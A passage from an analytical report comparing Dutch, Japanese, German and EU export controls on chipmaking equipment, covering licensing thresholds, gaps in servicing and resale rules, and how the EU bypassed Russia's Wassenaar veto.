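| 7 September 2024 | Less precise immersion DUV scanners added | 9 at first, then 5 a year |
| 1 April 2025 | Inspection, measuring and cleaning tools added, with more deposition tools, equipment that speeds up controlled scanners, and lithography software | No figure |
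| 15 November 2025 | Tools remaining from the 2023 list moved to the EU's common list | No extra burden |

A pellicle is a thin membrane that keeps dust off the mask, the plate that carries the circuit pattern. The deposition tools build the layers that control how a transistor switches and that insulate the wiring. ASM International, a Dutch toolmaker separate from ASML, makes some of these tools, so the order covered more than lithography from the start.

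The 2025 additions cover more of the factory's equipment, including machines that find defects of 21 nanometres or less on patterned wafers and machines that measure the alignment of two layers to within half a nanometre. A factory that prints one layer in several exposures depends on such measurements because small errors accumulate. The software entry covers computational lithography software when its purpose is to design or produce patterns on DUV masks. This software uses models to predict how a pattern will print and adjusts the mask to compensate.

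In October 2024 the Netherlands adopted a second national list under Article 9, the Staatscourant's *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2024), which covered machines for 3D-printing metal parts, among other items. The government repealed it a year later, when the European Commission added everything on it to the common list. The repeal order, the Staatscourant's *intrekking van de Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen* (2025), also removed the tools listed in 2023 from the chipmaking list.

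The items left on the Dutch chipmaking list in November 2025 are therefore almost exactly those that ministers added in 2024 and 2025. The EU now controls the items in the first Dutch order but not those in the two extensions, which still rest on Article 9 alone. The move to EU control changed little for exporters because customs converted their existing licences automatically.

### A scanner between two regulators

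The order describes a DUV scanner by two measurements. One is its minimum resolvable feature size, an estimate of the finest detail it can print:

feature size = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and K is a constant chosen by the rule's drafters. A scanner falls under the Dutch order only if the formula gives 45 nanometres or less. Wassenaar's list uses the same formula and limit but sets K at 0.35, while the Dutch order sets it at 0.25.

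That small change puts the control boundary between immersion and dry machines. A typical immersion scanner has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35. Its feature size is 50 nanometres with Wassenaar's constant, so it is not controlled, but 35.7 nanometres with the Dutch constant, so it needs a licence. In a dry scanner the light passes through air, which keeps the aperture below 1. Even an aperture of exactly 1 would give 48.25 nanometres under the Dutch formula, so no dry scanner of that wavelength can meet the test for control.

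The other measurement, dedicated chuck overlay, distinguishes between immersion scanners. It is how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one it has already printed on the same wafer, and a lower figure means more accurate alignment. The 2023 order covered scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. This included ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors but not the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

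When the Dutch order took effect on 1 September 2023, ASML could sell a Chinese factory a scanner with a numerical aperture of 1.35 and an overlay of 1.6 nanometres, roughly the specification of the NXT:1980i, without a Dutch licence. The scanner met the order's feature-size criterion for control, but its overlay was 0.1 nanometres above the threshold. A factory that uses multi-patterning can make fairly advanced chips with such a machine.

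The United States closed this gap in October 2023. US rules normally do not cover a foreign-made product bound for China if controlled American content makes up no more than a quarter of its value. BIS removed that allowance for scanners with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres when they were going to an advanced-node factory in China. From November, a Dutch company needed a US licence to ship such a scanner from the Netherlands to one of these factories if it contained any controlled American content. BIS made an exception for machines that the exporting country controlled itself.

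The Netherlands used that exception the following year. The Staatscourant's *wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) added an entry for scanners with the same overlay range, above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. From 7 September 2024, ASML applied to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences to export these machines. According to its explanatory note, the order took effect quickly to spare the industry significant disadvantages.

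The new Dutch control was broader than the American one it replaced. The US rule applied only to advanced-node factories in China, whereas the Dutch order covers every buyer outside the EU, including a Chinese plant that makes simple chips for cars. A broader licence requirement need not lead to more refusals, however. Dutch officials could approve sales that BIS would have blocked, or the reverse, and the published thresholds cannot show which happened. The change clearly returned the decision to the Dutch government. The matching numbers suggest that this was a main purpose, though the note cites only the military uses of the chips.

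### How country-neutral licensing works

The Dutch government's announcement of the first order, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), described the order as "country-neutral". The same licence requirement therefore applies to a scanner for Taiwan, South Korea, the United States or China. Officials distinguish between buyers only when they assess the application.

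The exporter applies to Dutch customs and must name the final destination, the recipient and the end user. Customs may also ask for the sales contract, technical specifications and a statement of how the buyer will use the machine. The minister decides on the application and can attach conditions, for example to ensure that the machine arrives at the stated address and continues to be used as stated.

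The minister may revoke a licence if the exporter gave false or incomplete information or broke the licence conditions. The minister may also revoke it for reasons of national foreign and security policy, even when the exporter has done nothing wrong. On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the government had partly revoked a licence to ship two of its more advanced immersion models, which affected a small number of customers in China.

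The government presents this as a measured approach. When it extended the order, the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) stressed that officials would assess each application separately and that the requirement was "not an export ban". That describes the law correctly but tells a Chinese buyer little about its chances, because neither the order nor its explanatory notes give a standard for approval or refusal, whereas the United States has published its presumption of denial.

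This discretion gives the Netherlands something close to an end-user control for the tools on its list. It has no equivalent of the US Entity List, but it can refuse a scanner to any particular company, and the 2023 note says that officials need to check the end user and end use in advance. The power applies only to listed items, so it does not cover unlisted parts that a Chinese toolmaker might order.

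Because the Dutch controls are country-neutral, orders from chipmakers in friendly countries also need licences. The government's low estimates of licence applications suggest that it expected this burden to be small. The number of machines exported could be higher than the number of applications, since EU law allows a global licence covering several buyers and countries, and a single application may therefore cover many shipments.

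### Servicing and spare parts in China

The order applies to exports from the EU, so it does not affect the right of Chinese factories to run the many Dutch scanners they already own. The Netherlands can restrict the supply of things that keep these machines working, some much more effectively than others.

The Netherlands has the most control over parts. The order covers "specially designed" components and accessories for the listed tools, so a replacement module made for a controlled scanner needs a licence, as the scanner does, but a standard screw or cable that fits many machines does not. The 2024 extension brought specially designed parts for mid-range scanners under Dutch control, so it affected existing machines as well as new sales.

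Upgrades are easier to define than repairs. Since April 2025 the order has covered equipment that raises the output of a controlled scanner by at least 1 per cent, which is 2.5 extra wafers an hour for a scanner that processes 250. The threshold is low enough to cover most hardware that a factory would buy to increase an existing machine's output, even if the hardware does not improve precision.

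The order also covers software specially designed for the use of listed tools, and the technology, or technical knowledge, "required" for their use. The annex adopts the EU's definitions, under which "use" includes maintenance and repair, and "export" includes sending files electronically. An engineer in the Netherlands who emails controlled repair instructions to Shanghai is therefore exporting them.

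Two qualifications narrow this considerably. "Required" technology means only the part responsible for the machine's controlled performance, which leaves out much routine know-how. The EU list's general notes, which also apply, exempt the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain or repair an item that is uncontrolled or whose export the authorities have approved. It is unclear how this exemption treats a scanner that ASML sold before September 2023. No authority approved its export, because none needed to, but the same model is now controlled.

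The largest gap is repair work done within China. If an engineer there repairs a scanner with parts and knowledge already in the country, nothing crosses the EU's border and Article 2 of the order does not apply. Article 8 of the EU regulation covers technical assistance, including repair and training, but only for uses connected with weapons of mass destruction and certain military purposes. Making advanced chips for sale is not one of those uses, unless the Dutch government adopted reasoning similar to what BIS used in 2022.

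An amendment in January 2025 did not close this gap. It gave the order a second legal basis, the Strategic Services Act, but left Article 2 unchanged, so the order still prohibits unlicensed exports but not repairs. The explanatory note in the Staatscourant says only that adding the second basis was legally cleaner under the Dutch system of export control law. The likely reason is that the order covers software and technology as well as physical goods.

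Control over parts may make up for some of this, because a complex scanner cannot run for long without replacements. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the government was likely to let some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts in China lapse at the end of the year, which suggests that officials saw the licences as a way to limit maintenance. A refusal would take effect gradually, because Chinese factories can use parts they have in stock or take them from other machines, and the order covers neither practice. Some members of the US Congress want a much stricter regime through a bill called the MATCH Act. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill goes "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

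In a 2026 dispute, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV system could be operating in China, according to Bloomberg's sources. ASML denied it, Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. If such a machine were there, Dutch prosecutors could pursue whoever had exported it without a licence, and officials could refuse licences for its special parts, but neither could order the factory to switch it off.

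## Japan

Japan can control an export on its own authority, whereas the Netherlands needs a basis in EU law. A 1949 statute lets the cabinet and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) add chipmaking tools to the control list without a vote in parliament. METI first added a large group of advanced tools in 2023, and the government has added more chip items three times since. Japanese law gives the government less control over unlisted goods, repair work and resale abroad, although Japan bans exports to some named Chinese companies under its sanctions on Russia.

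### The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act

Japan's present export control system grew out of a 1987 scandal, when American intelligence discovered that the Japanese company Toshiba Machine was supplying the Soviet Union with nine-axis milling machines and software for making submarine propellers. More precisely cut propellers make less noise, which makes submarines harder to track. The sales clearly violated the rules of COCOM, the group that coordinated allied export controls during the Cold War. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) traces Japan's modern controls to the allied pressure that followed. The government made major amendments to the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act and created the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), a nongovernmental body that supports the export control system. These reforms responded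 to a failure to enforce rules the allies had agreed on, which may help explain why Japan then kept so close to agreed lists for decades.

Article 48 of the Act requires exporters to get permission from METI's minister to send certain goods to certain destinations. It applies to exports the government has "found to interfere with the maintenance of international peace and security" (English text from the Justice Ministry's Japanese Law Translation database), and a Cabinet Order lists the goods and destinations. Article 25 applies the same test to technology for designing, manufacturing or using those goods, including files sent abroad electronically. An exporter who ships listed goods without permission can be banned from exporting anything for up to three years.

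This test does not depend on agreement with other governments, so Japan can control items that the multilateral regimes have not listed. The Act also refers directly to international peace, while in EU law a court had to establish that "public security" includes external security. The main limit on this power is Article 47, which requires the government to allow exports with "the minimum restrictions" consistent with the Act's purpose. A company challenging a control would probably rely on that phrase, much as a European exporter would rely on *Leifer*.

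The Act does not list specific machines. According to METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025), the Act provides the framework, Cabinet Orders list the items, and ministerial orders give the technical details. The Cabinet Order for goods already had a heading for equipment that makes or tests semiconductors. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a law firm's note to clients by Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang (2023), explains that METI therefore only had to add specifications under that heading in 2023. Controlling a new kind of item that fits no existing heading also requires the cabinet to amend the order, but not a new statute.

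Under Article 51, the minister may also halt shipments of chosen items, or shipments to chosen destinations, for up to a month if the need is particularly urgent. In principle this could stop foreign buyers from stockpiling before a new control takes effect, though a month would have covered only half the notice period METI gave in 2023.

### The 23 tools of July 2023

METI published its draft on 31 March 2023, accepted comments until 29 April, issued the final order on 23 May and brought it into force on 23 July. The order raised the number of controlled categories of chipmaking tools from 10 to 33.

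| Process | New entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | Tools that form layers of cobalt, tungsten or ruthenium; tools that coat EUV masks |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion DUV scanners; machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating for EUV; EUV pellicles and the equipment to make them |
| Cleaning | 3 | Tools that remove impurities in a vacuum or dry a wafer after treating its surface |
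| Etching | 3 | Tools that cut deep, narrow holes or shape three-dimensional transistors |
| Annealing | 1 | Tools that use heat to remove gaps inside thin films |
| Inspection | 1 | Tools that check EUV masks for defects |

The entries match the Japanese industry's strengths in coating and cleaning. They also cover associated technology, so a Japanese company needs a licence to send a Chinese customer either a listed machine or its design.

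According to CISTEC's summary of the draft, *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), trade minister Nishimura said that advanced chips could threaten international peace if armed forces used them, and that Japan was complementing the Wassenaar Arrangement while taking other countries' recent controls into account. He denied that Japan was following the American rules of October 2022. He also said he had no particular country in mind, but few people took this at face value. Jiji Press wrote in its headline, *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023), that the ministry had exports to China in mind.

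The licence requirement applies to every destination, as in the Netherlands, but exporters can use a bulk licence, which covers many shipments, for 42 countries and regions. These are the Wassenaar members other than Russia and Japan, plus Taiwan and Singapore. Nishimura said that exports to the other 160 or so countries, including China, would need individual licences. METI's 2023 order does not name China, but it subjects exports to China and most of the developing world to this slower procedure.

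Exporters to China have one intermediate option, which according to Nakagawa and his colleagues is to seek a narrower bulk licence for sales to a single customer with whom they have a continuing business relationship. CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, written before the order took effect, called it unclear how freely METI would grant such licences for Chinese factories, which matters a good deal to toolmakers with regular orders from the same plant.

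Nishimura told reporters that the measure was not an embargo and that METI might approve a sale if it saw no risk of military use. This is consistent with Akin's report that Japan applies no presumption of denial. Hamamoto (2026), in *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained*, believes that licences for advanced tools bound for China are nevertheless hard to get. He works for a company that sells export control software, so his view is informed, but it is hard to check because he gives no approval figures. Nishimura also said that companies expected only a limited effect on their business, which suggests that they did not expect METI to refuse most of their applications.

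### Differences from the American rules

The Japanese list was broader than the American one in some respects. CISTEC compared it with 3B090, the American entry from October 2022, and found that a single Japanese entry, which includes tools for plating cobalt, covered about 95 per cent or more of 3B090. The other ten Japanese deposition entries covered tools that 3B090 did not.

One of those ten covers machines that form a layer of ruthenium, a metal for very fine wiring, from organometallic compounds while the wafer is between 20 and 500 degrees Celsius. A Japanese company needed a licence to sell such a machine anywhere, whereas 3B090 did not apply to an American company's equivalent. But the US end-use rule still required the American company to get a licence if the machine was going to an advanced-node factory in China. Japan had no such rule, so its controls were less strict than a comparison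 of the lists alone would suggest, and the gap that Willems had warned about, in sales of general-purpose machines, remained open.

Japan also listed immersion scanners, whereas CISTEC describes the American listing as one for deposition tools. The Japanese entry used the same formula as the Dutch order, including the constant of 0.25 that separates immersion machines from dry ones. As Nakagawa and his colleagues translate it, however, the Japanese draft had no overlay condition like the 1.50-nanometre limit in the first Dutch order. On that wording, a Nikon immersion scanner with an overlay of 1.6 nanometres needed a Japanese licence in September 2023, while a comparable ASML machine did not need a Dutch one.

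Japan's control also ends sooner than the American one. If METI licenses the sale of a machine to a buyer in a second country, Japanese law does not require another licence when that buyer resells it to China. According to CSIS, METI can ask the exporter to promise to report such a resale, but it cannot punish an exporter who breaks that promise. Residents of Japan are more restricted than foreign owners, because Article 25 also requires permission for deals they arrange between two foreign countries if a Cabinet Order designates those deals.

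The October 2022 US rules restrict American citizens wherever they live, but a Japanese engineer who has moved abroad can work for an advanced Chinese chip factory without METI's permission. CSIS believes Japan would have to amend Article 25 to stop this.

For engineers who still live in Japan, the sixth paragraph of Article 25 lets the government require permission for services to non-residents even when they involve no controlled technology. As written, this could include routine repairs. The government can impose the requirement only if it needs the restriction to fulfil an international agreement, contribute to international efforts for peace, or carry out a cabinet decision under Article 10. An unpublished understanding among three governments would be hard to treat as an international agreement or peace effort, and a cabinet decision would attract political attention. Allen and Goldston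 also describe Japan's services controls as limited to weapons of mass destruction. Still, the text suggests that Japan may be able to restrict some repair work without a new statute, if its government were willing to defend that reading.

### Additions since 2023

METI's next order took effect on 8 September 2024. It covered quantum computers, chips that work at the very low temperatures many quantum computers need, scanning electron microscopes for imaging chips, and technology for gate-all-around transistors, which chipmakers use in their most advanced products. In these transistors, the gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel on every side. METI also listed software that produces chip layout data from the microscope images. An engineer with both the microscope and the software could reconstruct the design of someone else's chip.

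The same order changed the thresholds for seven of the original 23 tools: the immersion scanners, four deposition tools and two cleaning tools. METI's slide deck on the order, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024), gives the reason as a "level playing field" in light of other countries' controls. The Dutch extension of controls to less precise immersion scanners had taken effect one day earlier. The dates suggest the two governments coordinated, and the stated reason shows that METI considered competition between exporters as well as military risk.

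US pressure continued in October 2024, when the leaders of the House committee on China wrote to Japan's ambassador asking for "urgent action" on tool sales to China. On 17 January 2025 METI announced a proposal to expand its export controls, with 21 additions by Allen and Goldston's count. The proposal covered chip testing and measurement equipment, design software, materials and chips, according to CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, which translates parts of it. It was more technically detailed than the earlier controls.

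The final version needed a Cabinet Order, which the government issued on 28 March 2025. METI added its technical specifications on 3 April, and both took effect on 28 May. According to METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025), the package also revised existing specifications, partly to reflect agreements in Wassenaar and the other regimes, and clarified the entry for equipment that reprocesses nuclear fuel. The amendment combined Japan's own additions with ordinary regime updates, and an exporter reading the resulting list cannot easily tell them apart.

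The most recent addition in force dates from 14 February 2026 and covers modules and equipment containing field-programmable logic devices, chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure after buying them. Japan already controlled some of these chips when sold separately, but an exporter could avoid the control by building one into a larger product. Hamamoto notes that the new entry does not come from Wassenaar.

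METI held a consultation on another set of changes from 19 October to 18 November 2026. One change would replace the term "sampling oscilloscope" with "real-time oscilloscope" in the electronics section. As of 6 November, METI had set no date for a final order, so exporters still had to follow the February 2026 list.

Since 30 December 2024, METI has also required companies to report some technology transfers before they sign the contract. The duty applies when a company shares certain manufacturing methods, for example by investing in a foreign firm or hiring one to make its products. CISTEC (2025) counts 15 technologies on the first list, including those for ceramic capacitors and carbon fibre materials. Hamamoto reports that METI added gallium nitride substrates, a base for some specialised chips, in August 2026. Officials learn of a transfer while they can still object, although a report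 is not a licence application.

### Named buyers and military uses

METI publishes an End User List of foreign organisations that it suspects of involvement in weapons development. An exporter must apply for a licence to send them even unlisted goods, unless the goods clearly will not contribute to weapons. METI's *外国ユーザーリストを改正しました* (2022) stresses that this is not an embargo list. The list had 670 entries in November 2022. After additions that included 42 in January 2025 and 87 in October 2025, it had 835 entries from 15 countries and regions.

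The October 2025 revision also widened the list's scope. The list had been limited to concerns about weapons of mass destruction and missiles, but METI's *Review of the End User List Providing Information on Foreign Entities* (2025) announced the addition of organisations linked to conventional weapons. Japanese officials had told Allen and Goldston that they planned a separate list of military end users, and the revision appears to serve much the same purpose. The grounds for listing are still much narrower than those for the US Entity List. BIS can list a company for acting against American foreign policy interests, so it can include a chipmaker or toolmaker with no proven link to any weapon. METI can list an organisation only if it has a concern about weapons, and the exporter can avoid the licence requirement by establishing that the goods are for something else.

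Japan has a stronger measure against named companies, a ban on exports to them, but uses it in response to the war in Ukraine. METI's 2025 slides list 56 organisations outside Russia and Belarus that are banned for this reason, 31 of them in China. The legal basis is probably the third paragraph of Article 48, which lets the minister restrict exports so that Japan can contribute to international efforts for peace. Japan can therefore ban exports to a named Chinese company under existing law, but it would have difficulty justifying a ban on a chipmaker that is not helping Russia.

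The October 2025 reform also changed Japan's end-use controls. According to METI, it became clear after Russia's invasion of Ukraine that makers of conventional weapons had used Japanese goods such as machine tools and electronic components. METI's *補完的輸出規制の見直しについて* (2025) adds that countries were increasingly combining civilian and military industry. Previously, exporters of unlisted goods to most destinations had to check for conventional military use only if METI sent them a notice. They must now check the use and the buyer for six groups of sensitive goods, including integrated circuits, machine tools and inspection equipment, and apply for a licence if they find a serious concern.

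METI can also send such notices for exports to 27 trusted countries, including the United States, the Netherlands and South Korea, if it suspects that a buyer there will pass the goods on. This reduces the resale problem slightly, because METI can intervene before the goods leave Japan, but not afterwards.

Even after the reform, the Japanese rule applies only when goods may help someone develop or make weapons, whereas the American end-use rule applies whenever a plant makes advanced-node chips, whatever the chips are for. A supplier sending an unlisted inspection machine to a Chinese plant must now ask about military links. If it finds none and METI sends no notice, it can ship without a licence, even if the plant makes the most advanced chips in China.

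### How far Japan departed from the regimes

Hamamoto calls the 2023 decision, which Japan took without waiting for consensus in Wassenaar, nearly unprecedented in Japanese export control. The earlier record supports him. On 6 October 2022, one day before the American rules, METI published an amendment that put the previous year's agreements of the international export control regimes into Japanese law. METI's *国際輸出管理レジーム会合の合意事項等に係る「輸出貿易管理令」等の改正の概要について* (2022), its outline of that amendment, presents the control list as Japan's means of carrying out the regimes' agreements. The list's numbering also follows the regimes, with separate sections for nuclear, chemical and biological, missile, and Wassenaar items. Japan had acted alone before, as when it tightened licensing of chipmaking chemicals for South Korea in 2019, but that dispute concerned the treatment of one buyer country.

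The controls broke with Japan's practice more than with its law, since the peace and security clause already allowed them. The idea was not entirely American. CISTEC sees the 23 tools as a first step in the cooperation with like-minded countries that a METI advisory committee recommended in June 2021, more than a year before the United States acted. But that recommendation was general and did not list machines. The draft came two months after the reported deal in Washington, which suggests that the talks decided when Japan acted and much of what it controlled.

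Japan has also continued to revise its controls to follow the regimes. An earlier set of slides, also called *Update on Japan's Export Controls*, separately lists 15 items that Japan revised for this purpose in February 2024 and four that it added that September to strengthen its controls on advanced technology. Additions outside the regimes no longer look exceptional. In April 2024 a METI report said the traditional framework was at a "turning point" and called for more flexible cooperation among countries, and Japan has added items outside the regimes every year since.

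Nishimura had promised in 2023 to work with other countries to bring the new controls into Wassenaar. If that had succeeded, Japan's controls on the 23 tools would have been an early adoption of a common standard. But the changes that Wassenaar announced for 2025 included no chipmaking tools, and Russia can still block their addition.

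## Germany and the rest of the European Union

EU law splits the power to control chipmaking tools between the Union and its 27 national governments, whereas Japan needed only its own cabinet to control the 23 tools. A member state can adopt the chip controls on its own under Article 9, as the Netherlands did and as Germany did in July 2024. The Union as a whole can adopt them only by adding tools to its common list. In November 2025 it added some that Russia had kept off the Wassenaar list, but only after every member state had agreed.

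### Who decides what

The European Commission updates the common list in Annex I of the dual-use regulation through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of national governments objects. Article 17 of the regulation allows only changes that conform to commitments the member states have accepted as members of the multilateral regimes.

The European Commission conceded in its *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) that the EU "does not have the necessary legal provisions" to adopt uniform controls independently of the regimes, "except in very limited areas". The CSIS survey of allied law quotes only the first half of that sentence, which makes the gap sound complete. Under one exception, governments can require a licence for unlisted cyber-surveillance technology that a buyer may use for repression, and the Commission can publish a common requirement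 if all member states agree on one. That procedure was still untested in January 2024, and it would not cover a chipmaking tool.

| Measure | Who decides | Who else must agree | Can it single out China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New entry in Annex I | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The member states, by accepting a commitment to control the item | No |
| National control list (Article 9) | One member state | Nobody | Disputed |
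| Licence for a listed item | The exporter's home state | Usually nobody | Yes, case by case |
| Sanctions | The Council | All 27 governments | Yes |

The exporter's home state issues the licence, even if the goods are elsewhere in the Union. The state where the goods are located has ten working days to object, and for most destinations its objection is binding. Any other member state that fears for its essential security interests can ask the licensing state to refuse, but this leads only to a short, non-binding consultation. The Dutch government could therefore ask Germany to block a sale to China but could not force it to do so.

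A licence requirement alone does not stop much trade. Member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024 and refused 487 transactions, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). China was the largest destination, with 25 per cent by value. These figures cover all dual-use goods, so they cannot show how often governments refuse to license a lithography machine. But they support Allen and Goldston's point about the EU's weakness, which is that it can oblige a member state to require licences, but that state can then approve every application.

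Sanctions do not have this weakness, because they can ban sales to a whole country or a named company. The EU restricted exports of certain dual-use goods to Russia in 2014 and greatly expanded the bans after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The white paper describes those bans as technically comparable to dual-use controls, and their main list is structured like Annex I. The EU could ban exports of chipmaking tools to China in the same way, but any one member government could veto the ban.

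### Article 10 and a second-hand scanner

The 2021 regulation also lets one member state use another's national control list. Article 10 covers items that are not in Annex I but that another member state controls through a national list published by the Commission. An exporter needs a licence for such an item if its own authorities have told it that the item is or may be intended for "uses of concern with respect to public security" or human rights. The Commission published the first compilation of national lists on 20 October 2023. The University of Liège (2023) noted that other member states could apply the listed controls to their own exporters from then on.

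Suppose that a chipmaker in Austria wants to sell a used ASML immersion scanner, with an overlay of 1.6 nanometres, to a factory in Shanghai, and that Austria has not put such scanners on a national control list. The Netherlands has controlled them since September 2024, but the November 2025 version of Annex I does not cover them. Used scanners are treated the same as new ones, because the general notes to Annex I cover used goods and also apply to the national lists.

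A Dutch seller would always need a licence for this sale, but the Austrian seller needs one only if the Austrian authorities send it a notice. To do that, the authorities must learn of the sale before the scanner leaves. Article 10 does not oblige the seller to tell them, although Article 4, which covers weapons uses, does oblige exporters to report what they know. If the authorities send a notice, the seller applies for a licence in Austria, and Austrian officials decide. They must inform the Commission and the other member states if they refuse, but they generally have no duty to tell the Dutch if they approve the sale or never send a notice.

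Suppose a dealer in the Netherlands sells the scanner to an Austrian company that plans to send it on to Shanghai. Article 11 lets a member state require a licence for the transfer within the EU if the dealer or the authorities know that the scanner's final destination is outside the EU, and if nobody will process it on the way. Eleven member states have introduced licence requirements for some transfers of this kind, according to the National Law Review. The rule does not cover a case in which the Austrian company uses the scanner for two years and then finds a Chinese buyer.

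It is hard to establish whether governments have used Article 10, because the notices are private. The European Commission's white paper reported in January 2024 that a majority of member states were using Article 10 to apply the published lists or planned to. That is good evidence of intent, but the white paper did not give the number of notices or refusals, and some states that planned to apply the lists may not have done so. Even the government that wrote a list does not find out which others have used it. Some member states cannot publish a general control under Article 10 because their national law does not allow it.

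The Commission sees this as a serious flaw. An authority that must write to each exporter separately will miss some, and companies can "forum shop" by routing sales through a member state without the control. The risk is probably small for new lithography machines, since nearly all of them come from the Netherlands. It is greater for used machines, components and measuring equipment, which more companies in more countries sell.

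### Germany's own list

Germany's power to act alone comes from section 4 of its Foreign Trade and Payments Act. According to Allen and Goldston, it lets the government restrict exports to protect essential security interests, prevent disturbances to German foreign relations, or preserve public order and security. An ordinance lists the controlled items, so the government can add to the list without a new statute. BAFA, the federal export control office, handles licence applications.

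The foreign relations ground in German law is broader than the wording of Article 9, which mentions only public security and human rights. It adds little by itself, because a German control on a dual-use item must also satisfy EU law. But in *Werner* the Court of Justice interpreted public security broadly enough to include many foreign relations concerns, so a German government that wanted to restrict a chipmaking tool would have little difficulty finding a legal basis.

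Germany used this power on 17 July 2024, when it added several items related to chipmaking to the ordinance, including equipment for wafer inspection and dry etching. Officials told CSIS that the purpose was to align Germany with the American controls, and that more additions could follow by mid-2025. The national list then had 20 dual-use items that the multilateral regimes did not cover. A year earlier, in its *Strategy on China*, Germany had promised to review the national list and to take account of China's policy of merging civilian and military industry.

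German officials also told CSIS that their export controls apply in principle to all countries, and that a restriction on a particular country must take the form of sanctions. If they are right, Germany could not adopt a China-only control on chipmaking tools without the agreement of the other 26 EU governments.

EU law seems more flexible than that, as *Werner* already suggested. Under Article 3 of the European Parliament and Council's regulation, a licence requirement under Article 9 can cover exports to "all or certain destinations". In *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026), a summary of the Commission's latest compilation, the barrister Maya Lester similarly explains that the national lists apply to all destinations outside the EU unless an entry states otherwise. The officials may have been describing German policy rather than a legal limit. They also said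 allies are effectively exempt from Germany's national entries, so in practice Germany already treats destinations differently. A control that exempts most friendly countries can have nearly the same effect as one that names China.

### The request about Zeiss

In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that senior US officials had asked Germany to stop shipments to China of optical components made by Carl Zeiss, one of the German suppliers for ASML's EUV machines. Allen and Goldston, citing the report, write that the German government was reluctant to act.

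The request makes sense as an attempt to control an earlier stage of the supply chain. A Chinese company that cannot buy a lithography machine may try to build one, and the optics are among the hardest parts to make. The Dutch order could not cover components shipped directly from Germany to China. Only Germany, under its own law, or the EU, under a common rule, could control those shipments.

Germany could probably have done what Washington wanted without naming either Zeiss or China. It could have put the optical components on its national control list for all destinations and then refused license applications for China, much as the Netherlands can with scanners. Zeiss's sales to ASML would have continued, since shipments to the Netherlands do not leave the EU. Sales outside the EU, including any to Japanese toolmakers, would have needed licenses, but Germany could easily have granted them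 for allied buyers.

This suggests that the reluctance had more to do with policy than with law. The officials' view that country-specific controls required sanctions may still have mattered, because the reported request concerned one company's shipments to one country. Allen and Goldston mention inspection and etching equipment among the additions made four months later, in July 2024, but not optics, so Germany may have preferred to copy American list entries rather than restrict a named company at American request. Zeiss has since criticised American pressure, warning that the MATCH Act would place a disproportionate burden on European firms, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

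### Spain, France, Italy and others

Spain acted slightly before the Netherlands, with an order in May 2023 that covered quantum computing, 3D printing and other emerging technologies. By July 2026 the Spanish list also included equipment for making and inspecting chips, along with surveillance systems and ammonium nitrate. In February 2024 France published controls on quantum computers and on equipment to design, make, test and inspect advanced electronic components. Italy also has a national list. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* includes Finland and Sweden among the countries with national lists, and notes that the lists differ in language, legal form and coverage.

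Finland's list is unusual because it covers chips more than the tools that make them. According to Lester, it includes the kind of high-performance processors that AI developers use, such as GPUs, and the computers that contain them. Lithuania went further than any of these countries in June 2023, when it used Article 9 to ban exports of aircraft engines, machinery, electronic devices and other goods outright. The declared aim was to limit the ability of foreign states to wage war in Ukraine, which governments normally pursue through sanctions. Lithuania imposed the ban in the name of public security, but that does not mean a court would accept it.

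A member state can use Article 10 to apply another state's control only if the Commission has published that control in its compilation. The July 2026 compilation contained entries from only Spain, the Netherlands and Finland, so Austria could not at that point have applied a German, French or Italian entry this way. This may matter less than it seems, because the Dutch and Spanish lists cover similar equipment and Annex I had by then absorbed some of the national controls.

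### How the EU got around the Russian veto

The white paper proposed adding to Annex I the items that Russia had blocked in the regimes but the member states had supported. It identified two ways to do this: the Commission could propose ordinary legislation, which the Parliament and the Council would have to adopt jointly, or use a delegated act, provided the member states confirmed they had made an international commitment to control the items.

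The European Commission chose the delegated act, and the recitals to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) explain how it met the condition. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had "all accepted, also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement," commitments to control additional items. The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September, citing its ordinary power under Article 17. The Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The list appeared in the Official Journal on 14 November and took effect the next day.

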